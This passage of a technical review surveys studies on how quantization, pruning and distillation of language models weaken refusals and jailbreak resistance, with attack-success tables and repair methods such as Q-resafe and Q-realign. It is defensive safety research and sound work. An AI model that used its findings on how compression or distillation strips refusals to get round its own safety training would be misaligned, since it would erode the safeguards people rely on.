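| Kadadekar | six, 1–7 billion weights | GGUF Q4_K_M | refusals within 2.7 points |
| Kadadekar | the same six | AWQ and GPTQ | refusals down 12–68 points with quality intact in 7 of 11 files |
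| Prasad and Pal | nine | AWQ | attack success equal or lower in seven |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | three, 7–8 billion | AWQ and GPTQ | safe answers in English: from 4.6 points lower to 0.7 higher |
| Rath and Maliakkal | three, 3.8–7 billion | MLX, 4-bit | new bias on 2–6% of questions |
| Ferrara | two, 27–31 billion | GGUF, 4.0–5.2 bits | rebuttals from unchanged to 4.4 points higher |

Bit-width explains a good part of the pattern. At 8 bits, refusals and attack success mostly changed by no more than a few points, apart from the failed SmoothQuant run. Below 4 bits, damage was common. Ferrara has no results between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, but the 3-bit files of Rath and Maliakkal fall in that range, at slightly more than 3 bits per weight once the steps stored for each group of weights are counted. Their results suggest that some models are already losing safety behaviour there, though they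 used smaller models and a different test. This matters for phones because memory limits which files they can run. A 27-billion-weight model takes 14.5 GB at 4.3 bits per weight, too much for a 12 GB phone. At 2.8 bits it takes 9.4 GB and might fit, but its rebuttal rate fell by 25 points.

The model family also matters, and the pattern appears in studies that used different tests. Qwen 2.5 7B apparently kept its refusals under AWQ and GPTQ in Kadadekar's study, changed little in English in Al Hakim and colleagues' study, and acquired the fewest new biases in Rath and Maliakkal's. Mistral 7B is about the same size but lost refusals in two studies and acquired nearly three times as many new biases as Qwen at 3 bits. Size probably matters too. Small models had the largest losses in several of the studies, and according to Al Hakim and colleagues, Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) found that larger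 models behaved more consistently across quantization methods. But small models often have weaker safety training to begin with, as SmolLM3-3B did, and none of these studies separates the effect of size from the effect of weaker training.

Kadadekar and Ferrara seem to contradict each other because they found losses on different kinds of test. Kadadekar found that small models became much worse at refusing harmful requests. Ferrara found that much larger models still refused, but became less safe when they had to continue a biased text at very low precision. The language of the test also matters, since a 4-bit model that passes safety tests in English may still have become less safe in Korean.

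The choice of quantizer is the hardest factor to judge. AWQ and GPTQ did far more harm than GGUF in Kadadekar's study, but Al Hakim and colleagues found only small changes in English with the same two methods. The studies agree on Qwen 2.5 7B, the only model they both tested. Kadadekar's largest losses were in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-2, which only Kadadekar tested, so those losses could come from the models' small size, from the quantizers' effect on these particular models, or from the way the AWQ and GPTQ files ran.

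## Whether distilled and pruned models keep their safety behaviour

Whether distillation seems to harm a model's safety can depend on what the model is compared with. The obvious comparison for a quantized model is the same model at full precision, but a distilled model can usually be compared with either its teacher or its own earlier state, because most students already had some safety training before distillation.

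### What to compare a distilled model with

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on answers, nearly all of them safe, that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to harmful prompts. They then tested the models with jailbreaks in ten languages. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the jailbreaks. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 12.5% before training to 13.9% after, so distillation accounts for only 1.4 points of its 10.8-point gap with the teacher. Gemma 2 2B's rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, so distillation accounts for 16.6 points of its 18.5-point gap.

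Comparing a student with its teacher measures how much of the teacher's safety failed to carry over, while comparing it with its own earlier state measures what the training changed. People also compare small models with large ones they were not derived from, but this reveals nothing about distillation, since the two models differ in training data, safety training and much else. The smaller model isn't reliably less safe, either. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested several models before any distillation and found that jailbreaks collected from the internet succeeded 21% of the time against Llama 3.2 1B and 40% of the time against Qwen 2.5 14B.

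Some student models are pruned copies of their teacher that are then trained to imitate it. A single comparison between student and teacher therefore measures the combined effect of the pruning and the training.

### Quantization, pruning and distillation side by side

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger compared all three kinds of compression in *UNICOMP* (2026). They applied seven techniques, mainly to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and tested the results on more than 40 datasets. The techniques included AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant, as well as two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT. Both pruning methods remove half of the weights, either anywhere in the model or in the 2:4 pattern, and SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

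The other two techniques combine pruning with distillation. NVIDIA's Minitron cuts Llama 3.1 8B to about half its size, either by dropping layers (the depth version) or by narrowing them (the width version), and then trains the smaller model to imitate the original. Low-Rank Clone gradually compresses the weights of Qwen 2.5 7B into a smaller network during distillation.

The safety score has three parts: refusal of plain harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, and correct handling of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Von Rad and colleagues divide the compressed model's score on each part by the original model's score and average the resulting percentages, so 100 means no overall change. The table gives the figures for Llama 3.1 8B. The team measured speed on an H100 with 1,024 input tokens and 16 output tokens.

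| Build of Llama 3.1 8B | Safety retained | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks resisted | Memory in use | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 87% | 87% | 20.4 GB | 955 ms |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 98 | 87% | 78% | 10.5 GB | 661 ms |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 84 | 89% | 37% | 10.5 GB | 730 ms |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 102 | 87% | 92% | 20.3 GB | 717 ms |
| Wanda, 50% | 101 | 78% | 91% | 20.4 GB | 938 ms |
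| SparseGPT, 50% | 101 | 80% | 87% | 20.4 GB | 949 ms |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 96 | 60% | 91% | 20.4 GB | 588 ms |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 99 | 68% | 91% | 20.4 GB | 590 ms |
| Minitron, depth | 86 | 36% | 88% | 13.7 GB | 548 ms |
| Minitron, width | 84 | 36% | 88% | 13.7 GB | 664 ms |

The overall score hides some large losses. GPTQ and Minitron retained about the same amount of safety overall, 84 to 86, but GPTQ lost jailbreak resistance while Minitron stopped refusing most plain harmful requests. The 2:4 builds scored 96 and 99, even though their refusal rates on harmful requests were 19 to 27 points lower than the original model's. The score hides these losses partly because it also counts harmless requests, where a model does better if it refuses less often in general. The depth version of Minitron gained 9.5 points on harmless requests, which partly offset its loss of refusals in the overall score.

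The two 50% pruned builds are not much use on a phone. Their files still take 15 GB, because the zeros occupy as much space as the weights they replaced, and they run less than 2% faster than the original. The 2:4 builds ran much faster on the H100, which has hardware for that pattern, but von Rad and colleagues measured no memory saving for them either. Among the builds in the table, only 4-bit quantization and Minitron cut memory use substantially. A 4-bit file takes 5.4 GB and a Minitron file 8.5 GB, so Minitron would also need quantization to fit comfortably on most phones, which adds another change to test. Minitron also takes far more computation to make. Von Rad and colleagues estimate that it needs 120 to 140 hours on about 256 GPUs, while GPTQ finished in 10 minutes on one GPU.

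Compression may explain only part of Minitron's drop in refusals from 87% to 36%. NVIDIA published its 4-billion-weight Minitron models as base models, which continue text and have had no chat training. Von Rad and colleagues say they used instruction-tuned models unless otherwise stated, but they don't name a chat version of Minitron. If they tested the base models, the lack of chat training could explain much of the drop.

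On Qwen 2.5 7B, the quantized builds had retention scores of 87 to 96, the two 50% pruned builds 77 and 78, and Low-Rank Clone 72. The pruned and Low-Rank Clone scores are low mostly because of jailbreak resistance, but the jailbreak figures look doubtful. Wanda, SparseGPT and Low-Rank Clone produce very different models, yet all three resisted exactly 35.00% of the jailbreaks. The original Qwen and the original Llama both resisted exactly 86.97%, which is also the share of plain harmful requests that Llama refused. Different models rarely agree to two decimal places over 1,300 prompts, so some of these values may be copying errors. On the other two parts of the score, these three Qwen builds kept at least 86% of the original's result.

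The automatic judge was also weak on jailbreaks. Its verdicts matched a human's on only 8 of 13 answers, partly because some jailbreaks ask for replies in odd formats, such as with digits in place of letters. On plain harmful requests they matched on all 13, so the Minitron result is more reliable than the GPTQ one. However, Al Hakim and colleagues also recorded their worst losses with GPTQ on Llama 3.1 8B, which is further evidence against GPTQ.

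Von Rad and colleagues then ranked all 17 combinations of model and method twice, by how much general performance they retained and by how much safety. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For example, the depth version of Minitron scored 60.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, almost the same as the original's 61.4%, but refused less than half as many harmful requests. The 50% Wanda build fell from 77% to 19% on school maths while its overall safety score held. With only 17 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and the estimate depends partly on the doubtful jailbreak figures. The result is still good evidence against using a knowledge test in place of a safety test, as Kadadekar also found for quantization.

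Distillation also reduced privacy more than quantization did, which matters on a phone that holds messages and contacts. The Minitron builds retained 62% and 70% of Llama's privacy score, while the quantized builds retained 88 to 96%.

### Pruning that removes whole layers

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) tests the effect of pruning whole layers from small language models of four families, which does make the models smaller. The models refused between 66 and 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29 and 51% afterwards. These figures come from a search for refusal phrases, which matched a human's labels on 92% of 240 answers. The search slightly undercounted refusals, but this error is too small to explain the drop.

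Retraining restored the refusals only when the retraining data included safety examples. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on a mix that included safety examples, the pruned model behaved much like the original, including the excessive refusals, and 1 million tokens were enough. In another run, a planning program divided the training data among skills and allocated none to safety. That model refused 6% of harmless prompts, which would look like a large improvement to a developer who tested only those, but it also refused only 50% of unsafe ones.

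The pruned Llama versions in *UNICOMP* that kept most of their refusals saved no memory, while the layer-pruned models and Minitron saved memory but lost many refusals. Pruning can also increase refusals. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights that contributed to unsafe answers, and the refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. That method prunes for safety and not for size, but it shows that refusals depend on which weights are removed as well as how many.

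Robot models are fragile too. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) found that pruning breaks vision-language-action models, though they can recover.

Llama 3.2 3B, also made by pruning and distillation, was reasonably safe after Meta gave it its own chat and safety training. In the experiments described next, it complied with only 3% of the harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard test set, before it was distilled again.

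### Distilling on harmless data

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested what happens when a developer distils a safety-trained model to make it more useful, using data with no harmful material. They distilled three larger chat models into smaller ones: Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen 2.5 7B into Qwen 2.5 3B. They trained the smaller models on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. The loss gave equal weight to the reference answer and the larger model's probabilities.

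They ran each distillation twice, once with the chat template around every example and once with plain text. They also fine-tuned each student on the same data without a teacher. This control is useful because Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself. All the tests in the table below used the chat template. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are collections of harmful requests, and the figures are attack success rates.

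| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned, plain text | Distilled, plain text | Fine-tuned, template | Distilled, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 12.2% | 29.8% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.1% | 27.4% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 20.4% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
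| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 35.2% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Distillation with the template made every student model less safe on both tests. Without the template, the loss of safety was much smaller, except for Llama on HarmBench, but the gain in usefulness was smaller too. Llama's score for how closely its answers match the reference text rose from 19.8 to 29.0 with the template and to 24.8 without it.

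The plain-text method protects the model only if users follow the chat template. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the template from the test prompts, attack success on SORRY-Bench was 41% for the Gemma student distilled on plain text, compared with 20% for Gemma before distillation. For Qwen, the rate rose from 45% before distillation to 58%, which was also higher than the rate for the student distilled with the template. This weakness matters for edge models because anyone who has the model file on their own device can send it prompts in any format.

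### Whether fine-tuning alone explains the losses

In this experiment, with the template, fine-tuning without a teacher did about as much damage as distillation in four of the six rows, differing by at most 2.2 points. Gemma's large loss on SORRY-Bench was slightly greater with fine-tuning than with distillation. Results on two further tests probably fit the same pattern, but Budathoki and colleagues seem to have entered some of the fine-tuning figures for Llama and Gemma as fractions instead of percentages. For example, their table lists 0.055 for Gemma, which would be close to the distilled model's 6.5% if it means 5.5%.

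The exception is HarmBench, where distillation with the template raised attack success more than fine-tuning did, by 17 points for Llama and 6 points for Gemma. The Llama figures are erratic, though. Attack success was 29.8% when no training examples had the template, 23.1% when half did, and 39.8% when all did. When only the teacher or only the student saw the template, it was between 11 and 14%, about the same as before distillation. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but on these numbers the damage occurs mostly when both models use the same format. Repeated runs would show how much of this is chance.

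Other work suggests that the teacher itself can make a student less safe. Zhang and colleagues summarise a paper then under review which found about 50% more damage to safety when students learned from the teacher's probabilities than when they learned only from its text. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) used teachers with unsafe habits and filtered the data before training the student. In an environment where the student could carry out real tool calls, it still behaved unsafely 20 percentage points more often than a control student trained on data in the same format. Fine-tuning on that format therefore can't explain the difference, although results varied widely between training runs. The student scored within 3 points of the baseline on general knowledge, science and maths tests, so a capability test would not have revealed the problem.

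A developer who distils a well-behaved teacher on harmless data should expect roughly the same risk of losing safety behaviour as from fine-tuning, and sometimes more. If the teacher's behaviour is unknown, there is an additional risk that filtering the training text does not remove.

### Distilling safety itself

Developers can also use distillation to make a student model safer by training it to imitate a teacher's refusals. Zhang and colleagues tried this with o1-mini as the teacher. They collected its answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained the students on the text alone, which makes their method a form of fine-tuning.

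All three students gave more unsafe answers after distillation, and the increase was statistically significant for all but Llama 3 8B, where it was small. Over repeated runs, the share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to an average of 19.7% for Gemma 2 2B, and from 5.7% to 8.6% for Qwen3 8B. It also rose in larger models, by 6.8 points for Gemma 3 12B and 8.4 for Llama 2 13B, but by only 0.9 for Qwen3 14B. Training all of Gemma 2 2B's weights instead of using LoRA gave nearly the same result.

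The content of o1-mini's answers seems to cause much of the problem. A third of them were careful, partly helpful replies to sensitive questions, such as a discussion of a controversial historical event, rather than simple refusals. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the simple refusals, the rate of unsafe answers fell below its starting point for Llama (from 12.5% to 5.9%) and Qwen (from 5.7% to 4.0%). Gemma's rate still rose, to 12.0%. With either dataset, all three models' school maths scores fell by between 4 and 9 points. The models still answered most of the maths questions they had answered before, but that is weak evidence about whether they now refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

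Part of Qwen's increase is less worrying because it came from improved fluency. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were irrelevant or not proper sentences. Training made more of them coherent, and some of those were harmful.

Pathmanathan and Huang studied a more elaborate method, deliberative alignment. A reasoning model, the teacher, receives a prompt and a written safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and then answers. The student trains on the reasoning and the answer but isn't given the policy, so it has to learn to apply the rules from memory. They used seven teachers with 1.5 to 70 billion weights and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion.

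Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts but did not reliably produce safer students. The clearest case is Llama 3.2 1B, which had an attack success rate of 18.7% on the WildJailbreak set of jailbreaks before training. Training with an 8-billion-weight Llama teacher lowered the rate to 11.0%, while training with a 14-billion-weight teacher based on Qwen raised it to 44.1%.

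Most students became safer than they were before training. Across five of the teachers and three tests, the four Qwen students improved in 57 of 60 comparisons, often by half or more, but Llama 3.2 1B got worse in 10 of 15. An adaptive attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded against Qwen 2.5 7B 68% of the time before training and 18% afterwards. However, Pathmanathan and Huang used the same guard model to filter the training data and to judge the results, which probably makes the students look safer than they are. Weak teachers also made the students less capable. Qwen 2.5 14B solved 44% of school maths problems when its teacher had 1.5 billion weights and 87% when its teacher had 32 billion.

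The students' safety gains were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, and many prompts whose first answer was unsafe got safe answers more than half the time. Choosing the best of eight answers would help, but a phone would have to generate about eight times as many tokens.

*SafeSteer* (2026) shows that a student model can learn a teacher's useful refusals without its excessive ones. The researchers had steered the teacher so strongly towards refusal that it declined nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. During training, the student wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's corrections. It became safer but, like the original model, did not refuse harmless requests excessively.

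### Rare cases in vision networks

Researchers in image recognition had noticed years earlier that compression can do damage that isn't visible in average accuracy. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared pruned and unpruned image classifiers with similar overall accuracy. The images on which the pruned networks typically gave a different answer from the unpruned ones were concentrated in a small part of the dataset.

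Overall accuracy can hide a large loss on a small group of images. If one image in a hundred shows a wheelchair user, and accuracy on those images alone falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 percentage points. A car maker could easily accept that drop without knowing that it came from images of wheelchair users.

*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) summarises several later studies that confirmed and extended the pattern. Paganini found the same imbalance across many models and classes. Tran and colleagues linked it to how close a group's examples lie to the boundary between two answers. Good and colleagues proved that pruning distorts how often a network recognises each class, even when every class has the same number of training examples.

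*Input-Layer Starvation* reports that much of this damage is avoidable in some small networks. It studied intrusion detectors for internet-connected devices. These detectors classify network traffic from a short table of measurements, and their first layer is very small. A common pruning recipe removes the same share of weights from every layer, including the first. Earlier studies used large image networks with thousands of weights in the first layer, and the usual software left that layer unpruned. In the small detectors, pruning every layer equally caused most of the uneven damage, and the loss of capacity caused a smaller part. An engineer who prunes a network for a microcontroller should check how many weights remain in the first layer and measure accuracy separately for each class.

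## Why safety behaviour can break while quality holds, and how it can be repaired

Several of the compressed models described so far refused far fewer harmful requests but scored about as well as before on general tests. Researchers often explain this with an argument that has three premises:

1. Refusal depends on a small part of the model, such as a few directions in its activations, a few neurons or the first few tokens of the answer.
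2. Compression introduces enough error into that part to change answers.
3. The methods that choose the compressed weights aim to preserve general output on ordinary text, so they don't correct errors that affect only refusals.

If all three premises are true, refusals can fail while average quality holds. Each has some support, but measurements of the models' internals don't yet explain why one model fails and another doesn't.

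### How a small shift can flip an answer

Suppose a model running at temperature 0 starts its answer to a harmful prompt with "Sorry" or "Sure", whichever is more probable. On 70 of 100 prompts it gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.95, and on the other 30 only 0.52, so it refuses all 100 requests. Compression then lowers the probability of "Sorry" by 0.03 on every prompt. On the 70 clear cases the probability drops to 0.92 and the model still refuses, but on the 30 close ones it drops to 0.49 and the model complies. The refusal rate falls from 100% to 70%, while the average probability of "Sorry" falls only from 0.82 to 0.79.

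Quality scores would barely change. In a 100-token answer, lowering one token's probability from 0.52 to 0.49 raises perplexity by about 0.06%. Developers also usually measure perplexity on ordinary text, which contains few refusals.

Compression errors may raise some output probabilities and lower others. But a safety-trained model already refuses most harmful requests, so these errors can remove many more refusals than they can add.

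The example explains small losses better than large ones. In Kadadekar's study, Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points after GPTQ quantization. A shift of 0.03 could cause that drop only if the model had been close to evenly split between refusing and complying on two-thirds of the prompts.

### Whether refusal depends on a small part of the model

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that remove or alter part of a model. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) summarises three of them. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the activations, strongly controls refusal. Removing it suppressed refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several such directions. Wei and colleagues (2024) traced safety behaviour to about 3% of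 the weights.

Restoring refusals seems to take much more than 3% of the weights. Zong and colleagues copied weights from a safety-trained model with 7 billion weights into its counterpart without that training. They tested the hybrid on 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. The hybrid refused 61 of them when it received all the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, but only 8 when it received the attention weights, which combine information from different tokens.

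Zong and colleagues also copied the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers. Layers 8 to 11 were the most effective block but produced only 13 refusals on their own. The team then added blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six main searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of prompts. On the 100 prompts, six of the seven blocks together produced 64 refusals, slightly more than all seven. The middle layers therefore matter most in these models, but they can't produce most of the refusals alone.

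Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, saw a similar pattern when they repaired a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B. Updating the 20% of weights ranked most important for safety cut the model's attack success rate from 42.2% to 13.9%, but reaching 1.8% required updating 60%. They did not test updating a random 20%, so we can't tell how much selecting weights by this ranking helped.

These findings are compatible with the work on single directions. A behaviour that depends on many parts can still fail when one of them fails, and the fragility argument requires only that damage to a small part can stop refusals.

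### Whether compression error reaches that part

Kadadekar took four internal measurements of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models and their six 16-bit originals. None of the measurements distinguished the models that had lost refusals from the others.

- **Refusal direction.** In every quantized model, the direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. That is a turn of at most 14 degrees. But cosine similarity ignores the length of the direction, and it doesn't show how far a given prompt pushes the activations along it.
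- **Safety-associated neurons.** Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization caused 1.39 times more error in these neurons than in the rest. The ratio was about the same in models that kept their refusals. These neurons may also simply be more active, which would tend to make their errors larger. Comparing them with equally active neurons would test this.
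- **First token.** Qi and colleagues argued in 2025 that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Kadadekar measured the entropy of the first token, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over the options. This is a weak test of Qi's claim, because a model that switches from 90% "Sorry" to 90% "Sure" has the same entropy as before.
- **Confidence.** Changes in how confident the models were did not predict the failures either.

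With only 11 quantized models, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The results are also consistent with the AWQ and GPTQ models refusing less because their prompts lacked the chat template. In that case, the loss of refusals would leave little trace in the weights.

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that rounding damages refusals especially badly. It compares the effects of 4-bit weights and random noise on Llama 3 8B. On HarmBench, attacks on the original model succeeded 10.7% of the time.

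| Version of Llama 3 8B | Perplexity | Average on 11 general tests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% |
| 4-bit weights (W4A16) | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% |
| Random noise in the weights | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% |

The noise damaged the model's general quality more than the 4-bit weights did, but damaged its safety less. Two other ways of counting successful attacks also showed less damage to safety from the noise, though one showed a gap of only about a point. If compression error were just random noise, a 4-bit model that had lost so little quality should have stayed safer than it did. However, the comparison covers only one model.

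### Whether calibration is to blame

Calibration usually uses ordinary text, such as the 128 Wikipedia passages that Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. They argue that the loss quantization minimises is a larger problem than the calibration text. This loss usually measures how far the quantized model's output is from the original's, and gives no extra weight to differences that affect safety.

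They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by changing only the loss function. The full-precision model scored 62.6% accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safe behaviour. With 4-bit weights and activations, three versions of the usual loss function gave 57.2 to 58.0%, and their own gave 60.1%. This improvement came without any harmful prompts in the calibration set, so a lack of safety examples can't fully explain the drop. Calibration also can't explain safety declines under round-to-nearest, which uses no calibration set.

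Quantization methods that also train the model can severely weaken its safety if the training data is harmful. Chen and colleagues applied three such methods to Llama 2 7B with only ten harmful examples, and attack success reached 71 to 85% at 4 bits. But training the full-precision model on ten similar examples raised attack success from 0.3% to 50%, so much of the damage comes from the training itself. GPTQ and AWQ use their calibration data only to choose how to round the weights, so that data influences the model much less.

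### Changes in the wording of refusals

Kadadekar had more success with the text of the refusals than with measurements inside the models. His screening score combines four changes from the original model: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the number of different openings per refusal, how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings, and their average length. He rescales each change to between 0 and 1, weights it by how strongly it correlates with lost refusals, and adds them up. A total below 0.10 counts as low risk, and 0.40 or more counts as high risk.

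For Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, the share of refusals starting with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, the number of different openings per 100 refusals rose by about 40, and the average refusal became 68 tokens longer. The score was 0.43.

The number of different openings per refusal was the best single sign, catching nine of the ten affected files, while the full score caught all ten. The raw change in refusal rate caught only eight. This is odd because a file counts as affected only if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points, so that comparison may have used a different count of refusals. Kadadekar also recalculated the weights with each file left out in turn and still caught all ten, but he had chosen the four features and the cutoffs using the same files.

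The score has limited practical value because calculating it requires the model's answers to harmful prompts, and a developer who has those answers could count the refusals directly. Every AWQ and GPTQ file also scored outside the low-risk group, including the two that passed the full safety checks. If those files ran with a different prompt format, the score may partly reflect the format.

### Four repairs

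A developer can try to protect refusals before, during or after quantization. Liu and colleagues train the full-precision model to tolerate small changes in its weights. Wee and colleagues change the loss used during quantization. Chen and colleagues retrain the finished quantized model with Q-resafe. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead uses quantization to restore safety that a model lost in earlier fine-tuning.

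| Repair | Model and format | Safety result, before → after | General ability, before → after | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | Llama 2 7B, 4-bit | attack success 17–42% → 1.8% | AlpacaEval 64–67% → 70% | 1.2 GPU-hours |
| Contrastive alignment loss | Llama 3.1 8B, W4A4 | SafetyBench accuracy 57.5% → 60.1% | 11 tests, 65.3% → 65.5% | about half an hour on an A100 |
| Q-realign | fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, W8A8 | attack success 44.2% → 8.7% | MMLU 48.3% → 47.8% | 40 minutes on an RTX 4090 |
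| Zeroth-order training, after ordinary safety training | Llama 3 8B, W4A16 | attack success 21.0% → 9.0% | 11 tests, 65.3% → 62.2% | 22 minutes, up to 82 GB of GPU memory |

The results aren't directly comparable because the tests and the starting models differ. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

### Q-resafe

Q-resafe teaches the quantized model to prefer its parent's answers to its own. It works in three steps:

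1. Both models answer the same prompts. The full-precision model's answer becomes the preferred one, so nobody has to label the answers by hand.
2. The program ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to it. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1. By default, the program selects the top 60% and updates the selection as training proceeds.
3. It trains a small set of added weights, restricts their effect to the selected ones, rounds the result and adds it to the quantized model.

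The training uses direct preference optimization, whose loss for each prompt is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(a) ÷ π₀(a)) − log(π(b) ÷ π₀(b))])

Here a is the full-precision model's answer and b is the quantized model's. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before the repair. β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as a becomes more likely and b less likely.

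Q-resafe saves time by updating only selected weights, but it doesn't make the model safer than training all of them. In two comparisons, ordinary preference training on all the weights brought attack success rates to 1.5% and 2.4%, while Q-resafe brought them to 1.6% and 2.4%. Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU-hours each time, while ordinary training took 9.6 and 3.8. Q-resafe also worked on Gemma 7B, lowering its attack success rate from between 21% and 39% to 10.1%, close to the original model's 9.2%. The repair was less complete at very low precision, leaving Llama 2 at 5.9% with 3 bits and 12.4% with 2 bits.

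Some of the damage that Q-resafe repaired may have come from training rather than rounding. The three quantization methods in this test also involved training the model on harmless chats, which can weaken refusals by itself. Chen and colleagues report no result for a full-precision model trained on the same chats.

The version of the repair for AWQ needs no training. It keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and stores the rest at 4. It was tested with an attack that varies the sampling settings. In the setting where AWQ did worst, the attack succeeded 25.1% of the time at full precision, 42.4% with AWQ and 25.0% after the repair. But if the default share of 60% of weights kept at 16 bits applies here too, the file averages 11.2 bits per weight, nearly three times the size of a 4-bit file, which would defeat the purpose of compressing the model for a phone.

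### Contrastive alignment loss

Wee and colleagues build on methods that rescale and rotate a layer's weights before rounding and apply the opposite change to its activations. Without rounding, the two changes would cancel out. The program learns the changes that make rounding least harmful, and the new loss alters what counts as harm:

loss = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − 0.75 × KL(base ‖ quantized)

KL is the same divergence as in distillation. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the safety-trained chat model over the chat model's 500 most likely tokens. The second pushes it away from the base model, which has had no chat or safety training, over the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. Because the calibration text comes from Wikipedia, many of those differences probably reflect style rather than safety.

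The gains are small outside Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.8 points for Llama 2 7B and 0.3 for Qwen2 7B, and general ability fell by 1.1 and 0.6 points. Wee and colleagues chose the factor of 0.75 and the 500 tokens while looking at SafetyBench results. Neighbouring settings scored between 58.1 and 59.7%, so the 60.1% is probably somewhat too high. SafetyBench is also multiple-choice, so it doesn't show whether a model refuses harmful requests. They report attack success for Qwen2 7B, where their method did best, but only in a plot without numbers. They did not test weight-only formats such as W4A16, which are common on phones.

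### Q-realign

Tan and colleagues start from the observation that harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different activations in a safety-trained model, and that fine-tuning blurs the difference. Their method has two steps:

1. For each layer of the original model, they train a simple classifier to separate the activations of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. It is more than 90% accurate in every layer.
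2. They quantize the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, and adjust the scaling and the range of the rounded weights. For harmless prompts, the layer's output should stay the same. For harmful ones, the activations should move further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, so that the model recognises them and refuses. This step uses 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones.

The results in the table are for a model fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful. Under the same conditions, attack success fell from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, while their MMLU scores dropped by 2.3 and 1.5 points respectively. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama 2's attack success rate was only 3.1% before any repair, so most developers would have less to repair.

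At W4A16, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 13.6% of the time, and the model scored 45.4% on MMLU. At W4A4, the attack success rate fell to 2.9%, but the MMLU score fell to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Tan and colleagues rightly treat the low success rate as meaningless because the model's text had become less coherent.

### Training for tolerance to small changes

Liu and colleagues begin with 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then disturb or quantize one layer at a time to find the layers where this harms safety most, and train those layers further with zeroth-order optimization. This method estimates which way to move the weights without calculating a slope directly:

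g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] ÷ 2β × v

Here θ is the weights, v is a random direction, β sets the step size and f is the safety loss. If the loss is 0.50 after a step along v and 0.46 after the opposite step, the program moves the weights opposite to v. Because it measures the loss at slightly altered weights, it favours weights where small changes, including rounding, do little harm.

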